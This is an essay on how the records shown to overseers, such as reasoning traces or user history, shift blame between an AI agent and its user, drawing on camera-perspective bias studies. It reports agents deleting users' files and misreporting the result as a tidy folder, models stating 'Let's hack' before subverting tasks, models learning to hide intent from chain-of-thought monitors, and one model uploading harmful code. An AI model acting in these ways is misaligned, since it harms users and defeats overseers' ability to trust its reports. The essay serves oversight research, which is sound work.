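# How what an overseer is shown affects blame between an AI model and its user

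## What an overseer sees and what it means to assign fault

An overseer, who may be a person or another model, mostly judges an AI system from records such as transcripts, logs or pairs of answers. The overseer decides whether the system behaved well and, if a user was involved and something went wrong, how to divide fault between the two. Overseers almost never read everything, so somebody has to choose the view, which is the part they do read and how prominently each party appears in it.

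Research on people suggests that this choice matters. The review *Illusory Causation in the Courtroom* describes how people credit a thing with more influence merely because it is more noticeable, an error known as illusory causation. Mock jurors judged a videotaped confession more voluntary when the camera had pointed at the suspect. An AI system's written reasoning, or an account of its user's troubles, might sway an overseer in the same way. It might also give the overseer relevant information, and telling these two effects apart is much of what makes the subject difficult.

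### One deletion, two views

Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent (a language model that can run commands on her computer) access to her files and types: "Clean up the project folder, it's a mess." The agent deletes, among other things, a subfolder named "old exports". That subfolder held the only copy of some interview transcripts, which she needs for a report due in the morning. A complete record of the episode would contain:

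- the request, one sentence long;
- her earlier messages, including a complaint an hour before that the agent kept asking for confirmation, and an instruction to stop asking about small things;
- her circumstances: the deadline, the lack of a backup, and a delete-protection setting that she switched off last week;
- the reasoning trace, meaning the text the model writes before or between its actions, which here includes a remark that "old exports" might still be in use and that asking was an option;
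- the actions: one listing of the folder, no file opened, one delete command;
- the outcome: the transcripts gone, and a closing message that reports a tidy folder.

Two overseers could receive accurate but different records of this case. The first sees the request, the trace, the actions and the outcome, which show that the agent wrote down the risk and the remedy, then deleted the folder anyway. Most readers would fault the agent for that. The second sees the request, the earlier messages, the settings and the outcome. From these, the case looks like one in which the user removed the safeguard, told the agent not to bother her, and kept her only copy in a folder labelled "old".

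The user context, meaning the earlier messages and the circumstances, does not always count against the user. If the user had written "wait for my approval before you delete anything", the same history would count against the agent. Something close to this happened when the agent OpenClaw purged the emails of the safety director of Meta Superintelligence. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the director said this happened because the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval. An overseer who saw only the last request and the deletions would not know about that instruction, which is the most important fact in the case.

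There are enough cases of this kind for researchers to count them. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported on a developer who wanted digital junk cleared off a computer and lost 700 gigabytes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. One came from a user of the coding tool Cursor who had turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicates; the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers found a cause in the model in 168 reports, in the harness (the program that carries out the model's commands) in 218, and in the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The counts overlap because many reports had causes in more than one place. Counting causes does not settle who was at fault, and these counts are a poor guide to how often users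 are to blame in general, since the researchers left out every case where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

### Three settings

The folder case could reach an overseer by quite different routes, and each comes with its own habits about what to show.

One route is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its responses. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such labels to predict what raters prefer, and the developer then trains the main model to score well on those predictions. In the simplest setup, raters see very little. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, describes a check in which annotators saw the user's prompt and two anonymized responses. A rater of the folder case would see the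 one-sentence request, a response that deletes "old exports", and another that asks about it. The rater would not see the user's history, and usually would not see the trace or the eventual harm.

Nobody asks this rater to assign fault, but the label has that effect because training can change only the model. If raters mark down the deletion, training applies the whole correction to the model, however vague the user's request was.

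Some projects show overseers more. Annotators in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of what agents disclose, read a story about the situation, the user's instruction and two candidate final actions. They saw an AI-written comparison of the two only after submitting a verdict, which they could then revise. The researchers chose this order to catch oversights without anchoring the first judgment, which suggests they thought the order of display matters.

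Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, list what an analyst typically gets: prompts, candidate responses, the label, often a timestamp and sometimes a rater's identifier. The data usually doesn't include what the rater had read beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also argue that averaging a large number of labels removes raters' errors if those errors are independent and centred on the right answer, but doesn't remove a persistent lean in one direction. They are concerned with strained or distressed raters, and they offer a hypothesis rather than a finding. Their argument also applies to displays, where the worry seems, if anything, stronger, since raters on a project normally share an interface.

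Many raters may have no settled opinion, which would make them easier for a display to sway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure reflects which raters were kept, so it doesn't measure how a different display would change their verdicts.

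In debate, two advocates, usually models, argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In the folder case, one would argue that the agent was at fault and the other that the user was. The judge often cannot read the underlying record and depends on the passages the debaters quote, so a fact that helps neither side may never come up. In a variant called consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, and a judge who cannot read the record sees only what that advocate selects.

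An incident reviewer works backwards from the harm, deals most directly with the question of fault, and should ideally see a wide range of evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, asks reporters to describe incidents as whole trajectories, with message histories, execution logs and the model's reasoning output preserved. Actual reviewers often get far less. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that existing processes rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (another name for the reasoning trace) or its browser history. Their framework sorts causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as an unclear request, and errors in how the agent understood or decided. A reviewer who has the user's public complaint and no trace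 can easily identify the vague request, but can only guess whether the agent had recognized the risk.

### Four judgments inside "fault"

"Whose fault was it?" runs several questions together, and a display can move one of them without moving the rest.

Causation is the easiest to establish and the least decisive. The transcripts would still exist if the agent had not run the delete command or if the user had not made the request, and perhaps if the protection had not been disabled. Judging intention requires the distinction that *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) draws between intending an action and intending its outcome. The agent deleted "old exports" on purpose, so far as a model can be said to have purposes, but nobody wanted the transcripts deleted.

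Foreseeability can mean what a party actually foresaw or what a reasonable observer could have foreseen. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors the second standard, which was whether observers could expect such harm from that type of action, regardless of what the parties knew. The choice of standard determines how useful a reasoning trace is. Under the reasonable-observer standard, the agent's remark about the risk adds little, since anyone can see that deleting unopened files is dangerous. If the question is what the agent actually foresaw, the remark is close to the best evidence available.

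Blame depends on all of this and also on a party's duties. Nguyen and colleagues used a model of blame from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In that model, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a party should have prevented it (because of a role, a promise or a warning) and whether the party could have done so with reasonable effort.

Experiments confirm that people keep these judgments at least partly separate. Carro and Lagnado gave participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely the outcome would have been without each of them. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, participants rated the AI at about 80 for causality and 74 for blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, those ratings fell to 62 and 47. The user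 then received almost 40 points more blame than the AI, yet participants thought the outcome depended about equally on both. In a further version, which added a developer who had ignored the results of a safety test, the user received the most blame and the developer the highest rating for foreseeability.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how far the separate judgments determine the final division of fault. One of their cases resembles the folder case. A restaurant owner tells an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system frees up space on a shared server by deleting old data without asking, most of which belongs to a neighbour. Across their cases, a party whose conduct met more of the conditions for blame received at least as much fault as the other party in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. When both parties met the same conditions, their shares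 came within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% with shuffling. The separate judgments therefore indicate the order of the parties but only loosely determine their shares. What an overseer is shown could explain the remaining variation, though ordinary differences between the parties' conduct could explain it too.

The options on the answer form also affect who is blamed. In the same experiment, 97 verdicts gave the AI system some fault. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and removed it from the form. In 71 of the 97, part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system. Some of that shift came from rescaling the remaining shares to 100%, but after allowing for this, the user or victim still took on more fault in 26 of 95 verdicts. In the folder case the user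 is also the victim, so an incident form without a line for the agent could shift fault to her in both roles.

### View effects and information effects

A view effect is a change in the fault an overseer assigns when the content stays the same but its prominence, its order or the overseer's role differs. An information effect is a change in assigned fault that comes from learning something relevant.

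Take two groups of overseers who read the complete record of the deletion. For one group the reasoning trace stands at the top in large type and the user's messages follow in small type; for the other group the layout is reversed. If the groups divide the fault differently on average, nothing in the case can justify the difference, because the case was identical. At least one group's average must be off, even if nobody can say which. That is why a view effect is a bias by definition. (The groups do have to read everything. A panel that stays folded shut removes content, whatever the designer intended.)

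An information effect is not in itself an error. The trace shows that, before deleting the folder, the agent had generated the option of asking, which bears directly on whether it could have prevented the harm. An overseer who shifts fault towards the agent after reading this is doing the job properly, as is one who shifts fault towards the user after learning about the disabled protection. Either might overreact, but showing that they did requires an independent standard for how much the fact should count, and such standards are scarce for fault. The trace also may not reflect what really drove the model, which makes it weaker evidence but no less noticeable.

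In practice, these effects usually occur together. A trace may run to several hundred words in the model's voice, while the user's request is ten words long, so adding the trace both supplies facts and makes most of the text about the agent. Comparing "trace" with "no trace" therefore measures the two effects combined. Occasionally, part of the record adds almost only emphasis. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts how Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes, which Baude later recovered from Dropbox. After the deletion, the agent wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." A reviewer who already has the log learns almost nothing about the event from that sentence, but it gives them a judgment of fault written by one of the parties.

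### The evidence available

No published experiment appears to have compared showing an overseer the model's reasoning with showing them the user's circumstances and measured who gets the blame. Three lines of research offer indirect evidence. The camera experiments isolate the effect of viewpoint, but they involve people judging other people. Studies of raters and model judges test whether extra material changes a verdict, but the verdict is usually about quality or safety, and the studies seldom hold the content fixed. Experiments on blame between an AI system and its user measure the relevant outcome, but they mostly vary the events in the story rather than how those events are presented.

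Carro and Lagnado retold the story of the AI that hacks banks on its own initiative, this time describing the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The user's part did not change, but the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28 and the user's causality rating halved. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so a higher rating for one did not require a lower rating for another. The drop looks like an effect of devoting more of the account to the machine. However, the comparison does not isolate that effect, because the retelling also added details about how the components worked, and the comparison group came from an earlier study that recruited its participants separately.

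## What the camera experiments found

Carro and Lagnado changed the wording of their story when they gave the machine a larger part in it. Psychologists have a cleaner way to make one party prominent, which is to keep the event the same and change the viewpoint from which people watch it. They did this with ordinary conversations in the 1970s, then with police interrogations, and more recently by comparing police body cameras with dashboard cameras.

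### Where the observer sits

In 1973 the psychologist Michael Storms tested whether people explain behaviour differently after seeing it from a different viewpoint. According to O'Connor (1984), *Trait Ascription, Causal Attribution and the Actor-Observer Hypothesis*, two people held an unstructured conversation while two observers each watched one of them. Some participants then saw a videotape. One group saw the same view again, while another saw the reverse, so that each speaker watched himself and each observer watched the other speaker. Everyone then rated how much the speaker's own characteristics and the situation had each caused his behaviour.

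Speakers who saw no tape, or saw the familiar view, gave more weight to the situation in explaining their behaviour than observers did. But speakers who had just watched the reversed tape, which showed them from outside, attributed more of their behaviour to their own dispositions than observers did.

Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske published a simpler demonstration in 1975, summarised in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* by Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues. Observers sat at different places around two people having a casual conversation, then rated how much each person had influenced it. They rated the person they were facing as more influential. Where an observer sits has no bearing on who steered the conversation, so this is a plain case of illusory causation. Psychologists call the prominence of the person being faced "salience". According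 to O'Connor, other researchers produced the same effect by putting one speaker under a bright light, in a rocking chair, or in a boldly striped shirt.

Attempts to replicate Storms's result have had mixed outcomes. O'Connor reports that Uleman and colleagues repeated the study and found no effects. *Effects of Time and Perceptual Orientation on Actors' and Observers' Attributions* describes some of Storms's original results as equivocal and tries to recreate the effect with a simpler design. However, *The Attributional "Double Standard"* (Schlenker, Bonoma and Forsyth, 1977) lists several experiments that reproduced the reversal.

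They also report an objection from Dennis Regan and Judith Totten that matters more here than the replication record. Seeing a conversation from the other side gives a person new information, such as what the second speaker was doing all along, so the Storms and Taylor–Fiske designs can't fully separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of information. Regan and Totten tried to avoid this problem by changing the instructions, asking some observers of a taped conversation to empathise with the person they were watching. Those observers gave more situational explanations than observers with ordinary instructions.

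### One interrogation, three cameras

The question became practically important because of confessions, which American courts are supposed to admit only if the suspect gave them voluntarily. Police in the United States and many other countries usually film interrogations from behind the interrogator, with the camera on the suspect. If people overestimate how much the person they see best caused what happened, this camera position will make a confession seem more voluntary than it was. Psychologists call this effect camera perspective bias.

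Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, ran the first test. Three cameras filmed the same mock interrogation, in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting and she denies it but eventually confesses. One camera showed the front of the suspect and the back of the detective's head and shoulder. A second showed the front of the detective and the back of the suspect's head and shoulder. The third gave an equal-focus view, with both people in profile. Twenty-four summer-school students at the University of Virginia watched, eight to each tape, and rated on a nine-point scale how far the detective had coerced the confession.

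The average was 3.13 with the suspect in focus, 4.75 with equal focus and 6.75 with the detective in focus. Confidence was almost the same in every group (6.88, 6.88 and 6.63 out of nine), even though viewers of the detective-focus tape could hardly see the suspect. Viewers of the suspect-focus tape also attributed more of her behaviour, such as her nervousness, to her character.

That is a large shift, but the experiment was very small and used only one invented crime. It also didn't show which tape misled people. A follow-up in 1992 addressed this by adding two formats with no camera angle, an audiotape and a written transcript. *Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2001), a review of fifteen of the group's experiments, reports the results. Each of the 172 participants judged one of three new confessions, to rape, burglary or drug trafficking, on an index of voluntariness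 from 3 to 27. The suspect-focus tape scored 17.32, the equal-focus tape 14.27, the audiotape 14.75 and the transcript 15.42. The last three did not differ significantly, and the pattern held for all three crimes. This suggests that focusing the camera on the suspect, rather than filming itself, made the confessions seem more voluntary.

The transcript is a less reliable baseline than this suggests, because the research group's accounts of the 1986 experiment conflict. According to their 2001 review, it had no comparison other than video. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, a 2002 article by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, mentions 1986 participants who read only a transcript and whose judgments were closest to those of the detective-focus group. If the 2002 account is right, transcript readers' judgments were near one extreme in the 1986 experiment but near the middle in the other.

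The audiotape result helps answer Regan and Totten's objection. Each camera catches expressions that the others miss, so even three simultaneous recordings differ in content. But people who saw no faces gave about the same ratings as people who saw both parties equally. In a later experiment with 138 viewers, the suspect-focus tape again produced higher voluntariness ratings than the equal-focus tape (19.01 against 17.14), but ratings of the suspect's credibility were about the same (14.18 against 14.55). The higher voluntariness ratings evidently did not come just from viewers finding the suspect more believable because they could look him in the eye.

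The camera angle did not affect ratings of the suspect's guilt in the 1992 experiment. It did in most of the later ones, though often less than it affected ratings of how voluntary the confession was. In one later experiment, eighty-six students watched a 30-minute re-enactment of the interrogation of Bradley Page, a college student convicted of manslaughter largely on the strength of a disputed confession. Voluntariness ratings fell from 20.32 with the suspect in focus to 18.14 with equal focus and 16.29 with the detective in focus. Guilt ratings fell only from 8.62 to 8.34 to 8.21 on a nine-point scale, and the recommended sentence fell from 7.72 to 7.31 to 6.57. Statistical modelling suggested that the camera affected guilt ratings mainly by changing how voluntary the confession seemed, which makes sense because the tape shows how the confession came about but doesn't show the crime.

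### From ratings to verdicts

A two-point shift on an index may not change any decision. To test whether it would, Lassiter's group staged a condensed version of Page's trial in a real courtroom, with a retired judge, two practising lawyers and six witnesses. The trial ran for about three hours, including the confession. The 205 mock jurors were students and adults from three Ohio communities.

Lassiter and colleagues report in the 2002 article that 31% of jurors who saw the suspect-focus confession voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who saw the equal-focus version. Almost the same shares, 31% and 16%, thought the confession was voluntary. Students and other adults responded alike. The judge told some jurors not to let the camera's perspective influence them, but this made no reliable difference to the verdicts. The effect is small to medium by the usual statistical conventions,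 but it amounts to a difference of about one juror in six.

A second experiment used the same trial with 42 adults and compared equal focus with a camera on the interrogator. After deliberating, 40% of the equal-focus jurors voted guilty, compared with 5% of the interrogator-focus jurors. This large difference is probably less reliable than it looks, because the significance test treated the jurors as independent even though they had discussed the case in groups. In an earlier experiment with deliberation, the same researchers had analysed group averages for this reason.

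A third mock trial, with 52 adults, only partly reproduced the earlier results. It followed the case of Peter Reilly, a teenager who confessed to killing his mother before later evidence cleared him. The camera had no significant effect on participants' yes-or-no answers about guilt or voluntariness, although their ratings followed the earlier pattern. Voluntariness averaged 12.66 with Reilly in focus, 11.60 with equal focus and 7.46 with the detective in focus. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned sample size because participants disliked sitting through the 40-minute confession twice, so the sample may have been too small to show an effect on verdicts.

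The right answer is known in Reilly's case, and viewers who watched his interrogator came closest to it. This does not show that a camera on the interrogator gives a more accurate view in general. Because Reilly was innocent and, like Page, had faced heavy pressure, any view that drew attention to the pressure would have moved people towards the truth in his case. Lassiter and colleagues raise this point and leave open what would happen with a guilty suspect. An overseer's display could pass a test in the same way, by favouring the party who happened to be innocent in the test cases.

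Two later studies extended the finding. In 2005, Lassiter and colleagues tested whether people who habitually seek complex explanations for behaviour resist the bias. Among 91 students, 96% convicted after watching the suspect-focus version of Page's confession and 83% after the equal-focus version, and the complex thinkers were no more resistant than the rest. *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations* (Lassiter, Ware and colleagues, 2009) used police recordings of actual suspects in two experiments. One compared judgments of two authentic confessions. The other is easier to interpret because it used a single recording that showed both parties equally, edited into suspect-focus and interrogator-focus versions. The bias appeared in both experiments, so it does not depend on actors and scripts.

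The bias therefore persists when the crime, length, audience or realism changes. But one laboratory produced most of this evidence, and several experiments reused Page's confession, so the studies are less independent than a reader might assume from their number.

### Why the camera matters

Lassiter's group suspected that the camera angle affects judgments of cause while people are still watching. An alternative explanation is that people remember more about the person they could see and later treat what they remember as what mattered. To test their idea, the researchers asked 104 viewers of a two-person conversation to press one button whenever Person A did something meaningful and another whenever Person B did. Viewers marked more meaningful actions by the person the camera favoured and also rated that person as more of a cause. Once the researchers accounted for the button presses, the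 camera angle had no significant further effect on the causal ratings.

A follow-up experiment used a confession and 83 viewers, half of whom had no buttons, and found that pressing the buttons had not itself created the effect. In another experiment, 66 viewers remembered more about the favoured person, and recall and button presses each contributed separately to the causal ratings. Memory therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but not all of it. *Illusory causation* (2002), which covers four experiments, concludes that a person's literal point of view changes how they first extract information from an interaction, and that this affects their judgment of who caused what.

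These results were largely correlational. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) tested the role of perception more directly by interfering with it. In three experiments, participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim before they watched the confession. While watching, one group had to keep the victim's face in mind and another had to rehearse an eight-digit number. Picturing something uses the same mental resources as seeing, while rehearsing a number uses others. Only the imagined face disrupted the bias, as expected if the bias comes from perception.

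### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

In the experiments described so far, the camera always pointed at someone. A body camera points outward from the person whose conduct is in question, so that person is mostly missing from the picture. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments, with 2,119 participants, comparing body camera footage with dashboard camera footage, which shows the same person from outside. These experiments come from a different research group and measure intent, blame and punishment, which are closer than voluntariness to what an overseer of an AI system has to decide.

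In the first experiment, 250 people watched silent footage of three real incidents, two police shootings and one in which an officer broke a suspect's car window. People who saw body camera footage rated the officer's actions as less intentional (5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale). The gap was 0.43 standard deviations for intent, 0.63 for blame and 0.76 for recommended punishment. Two further experiments used a staged scene in which one person bumps into another, filmed by both kinds of camera at once. Viewers of the body camera footage again judged the wearer's actions to be less intentional.

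Turner and colleagues ran two tests of whether sympathy explains the gap, and neither supported it. The idea is that body camera footage puts viewers in the officer's position, so they excuse the officer as they would excuse themselves. If so, telling people to imagine being in the officer's shoes should bring dashboard camera viewers into line with body camera viewers. Some participants were told to do this and followed the instruction, but the gap remained (5.12 against 5.94 with the instruction, 5.26 against 5.82 without it). The researchers also reasoned that an officer needs excuses more when something has gone badly wrong, so they told some viewers that the broken glass had injured a baby or that the man who was shot was innocent. This did not significantly change the gap either.

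The visibility of the person's body explained the ratings better. In the sixth experiment, people watched deliberate, trivial acts such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. Ratings of intent averaged 4.97 when a chest-mounted camera showed nothing of the person's body. They averaged 6.46 when a shoulder-mounted camera showed arms or feet, about the same as the 6.40 for the outside view. The seventh experiment repeated this and added a version of the chest footage with the wearer's name and photograph. These made little difference, with intent averaging 5.48 with them and 5.42 without them, compared with 6.58 when limbs were visible. Across all 26 videos in the project, the share of time the person was on screen predicted how intentional the act seemed. Once the researchers controlled for that, the type of camera added no significant predictive power.

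Turner and colleagues suggest that an arm has an effect where a face does not because moving limbs show how the event unfolds and give cues to the person's state of mind, which a still picture can't do. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim that salience alone explains the results, since a viewer who sees a hand push a cup has better evidence of intent than one who sees a cup fall over. Some of the gap in these two experiments may therefore come from this extra information. The researchers also filmed these scenes separately for each camera, with actors who had rehearsed the same movements, so the versions matched closely but not exactly. The staged bump is the purer comparison because both cameras recorded it at once.

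The last experiment added a group who saw no video. The 203 participants were adults eligible for jury duty in Illinois. All read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, startling the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Some then watched 70 seconds of footage from one camera or the other. Everyone rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict on four charges.

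| What participants saw | Mean intent rating | Indict for assault | Indict for battery | Indict for aggravated battery | Indict for official misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 48.6% | 52.8% | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 70.6% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 79.4% |

Participants who watched body camera footage again saw less intent and indicted less often than those who watched footage from the other camera, although the differences on official misconduct were not significant. Participants who read about the event instead of watching it saw the least intent but were among the readiest to indict. Turner and colleagues had expected the opposite on intent and say the result is at odds with their account. They found that intent only weakly predicted indictment, and they suggest that readers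 may have imagined a different event from the one on the video.

This anomaly matters for anyone measuring how a display affects judgments of fault. The researchers would have concluded that a written report makes people more lenient if they had asked only about intent, and harsher if they had asked only about indictment. The anomaly also makes it harder to treat text as a neutral baseline for video.

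### Two opposite predictions for a reasoning trace

In the folder case from the previous section, the observer has to decide how much of the deletion to attribute to the agent and how much to the user who instructed it. Someone watching an interrogation has to make a similar judgment when a suspect confesses under pressure from a detective.

A reasoning trace can be read as a camera pointed at the model. It shows the agent noticing that the "old exports" may still be in use, considering whether to ask, and going ahead, while the overseer sees only a one-sentence request from the user. On this reading, the confession experiments would predict that overseers see the deletion as the agent's own free act, discount the user's part in it, and blame the agent more than they would without the trace.

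But a trace also records events from the model's position, like body camera footage. It may mostly describe what the model faced, such as a cluttered folder, a user who had complained about confirmations, and a protection setting that was already off. The reader then focuses on the user and the files rather than on the model. In that case, based on the body camera experiments, readers would be expected to rate the model's actions as less intentional and to blame it less.

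Both predictions could be right, for different traces. Turner and colleagues found that the gap closed when viewers could see the wearer act, so a trace's effect may depend on whether it shows the agent acting. A passage in which the agent weighs asking against deleting and chooses to delete would be the closest textual equivalent to seeing the wearer's arm. A passage that lists file names and quotes the user's instructions would be more like footage from the chest camera. If the comparison holds, putting the model's name and logo at the top of the page should have as little effect as the photograph did. Nobody has tested any of this, and an experiment that lumped all traces together might find no average effect even if some traces raised blame and others lowered it.

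User context has the same ambiguity. A reviewer's summary of the researcher's deadline and missing backup focuses on her, while her own messages show the agent from her point of view, ignoring her or asking too many questions.

There are good reasons to doubt that the visual results carry over to reading at all. The best evidence on mechanism traces the bias to perception, because picturing a face disrupted it and rehearsing a number did not. This suggests that the bias depends on seeing one party better than the other, whereas a sentence about the user is as easy to read as one about the agent. The experimenters used transcripts as a comparison free of camera angle, and none of these experiments tested whether rearranging a transcript would change the verdict. Regan and Totten's objection also applies much more strongly to adding a trace than to moving a camera, because a trace adds evidence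 as well as emphasis.

However, part of the effect in the camera experiments came through memory, and that part could also occur with written text. A reader who reads four hundred words about the agent and ten about the user will probably remember more about the agent. If so, how much the text says about each party, and in what order, would matter more than whose point of view it takes.

A few studies have changed point of view with words alone. Schlenker and colleagues had 168 students read short scenes in which someone expresses a liking for a person or a political party. The text called this character "you" for half the students and used initials such as "T.N." for the rest, but was otherwise the same. Students who read about T.N. were more inclined to predict that the character would act on the stated attitude, for instance by lending the friend money (151.5 against 142.9 on a combined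 scale), and were more confident in their predictions. In *Effect of memory perspective on retrospective causal attributions*, researchers asked participants to recall a conversation of their own, either through their own eyes or as if watching from outside. Those who remembered it from outside attributed more of their behaviour to their own dispositions, as Storms's speakers had after watching themselves on tape.

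A change of viewpoint can affect how people explain behavior even when nothing on a screen changes. The effect isn't dependable, since Turner and colleagues' instruction to imagine being the officer made no difference. Neither of the two studies that used only words measured blame. Their texts also differ from a trace, because they described either the reader or a stranger identified by initials, while the "I" in a trace is the agent. A reader could take the trace as an invitation to see events from the agent's viewpoint or as testimony from a suspect.

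## Deciding whether human raters see the model's reasoning

A rating project can handle the reasoning trace in several ways. In the folder case, raters might compare a response that deletes "old exports" with one that asks about it. They might see only the request and what the agent did, or they might also see a trace above each response. Or they might judge the responses without the traces, then read the traces and judge again, and the project would keep both verdicts.

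The camera research supports opposite predictions about which way a trace would shift blame. More direct evidence comes from studies of how well people check written reasoning and how easily it persuades them, though almost none of them measured blame.

### What laboratories do with reasoning

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of what reads their models' reasoning mostly concern automated readers. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that frontier reasoning models commonly state their intentions in the reasoning trace, even writing "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that a second model reading the trace can flag this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call such monitoring an important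 part of OpenAI's safety strategy. AI News reported in 2026 that OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents with a system that reads the whole record of each session, including every trace.

The March 2025 article also warns that if developers apply strong supervision directly to the trace, a model can learn to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. This suggests letting monitors read the trace but not using it to compute the reward.

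Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes how that separation can fail. A technical error exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's traces. Anthropic had also exposed the traces of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research suggests testing for such leaks by altering only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. A rating project could run the same test on its raters.

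These statements don't describe what a human rater sees on screen, but the warning still applies because in RLHF a rater's label feeds into the reward. If raters mark down the deletion because its trace mentions the risk, and the reward model also reads traces, the main model could earn a better score by deleting the folder without mentioning the risk.

A project can avoid most of that pressure by showing traces to raters but not to the reward model. Some may remain even then, because rewarding a model's output may also shape its reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that this is the main way Anthropic's training affects its models' reasoning, since the models don't sharply separate thinking from output.

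### What a trace adds to the evidence

Raters who never see the trace can't tell whether the agent recognized the risk, and they have less information about where an error began. The agent might have misread a vague request, or it might have understood it and later assumed that a backup existed. The user has some part in the first mistake but very little in the second.

Intent is harder to read from a trace than these examples suggest. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload harmful code to PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get most of the software they install. The model repeatedly wrote in its trace that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was on the real internet. A rater who saw only the upload would probably call it a deliberate attack. If the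 rater also saw the trace, they might call it an honest mistake. Anthropic, which could compare the trace with the environment, described recklessness and a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence.

The reason a model states may also not be the one that produced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which researchers gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning traces mentioned using them. Traces that omitted the use of a hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, and models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. This is a problem for raters, who most need help on hard questions and may well take length as a sign of care.

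In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that developers should stop offering reasoning to users as an explanation. They present no new data, and they accept that reasoning can improve accuracy and help with moderation. They also observe that users often see a summary written by a smaller model, or just a status label such as "planning", instead of the reasoning trace. This matters for any rating project because raters who receive a summary are judging one model's conduct through another model's description of it.

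### How well people check written reasoning

People who argue for showing traces assume that raters can use them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption with 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a text. A model wrote step-by-step reasoning for each, ending in a judgment that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers then edited some of the reasoning to remove a critical step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they would trust the system to make similar ones.

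| Reasoning shown | Participants who flagged an error | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but has to notice that something is missing to spot an omission. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples, depending on the model.

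Participants who missed an inserted error agreed with the judgment and trusted the system about as much as those who read sound reasoning (4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust). Those who caught the error gave lower ratings (3.30 and 1.99). Catching the error may not have caused the lower ratings, since people who already agreed with a judgment may have checked the reasoning less carefully.

In the folder case, the agent's worst lapse may be an omission, such as failing to check for a backup. A rater would have to notice that this step is missing from the trace, while the remark about the risk is easy to see and quote. Showing traces could therefore lead raters to punish an agent more for writing down a risk than for never considering it, even though an agent that never considers the risk is no safer.

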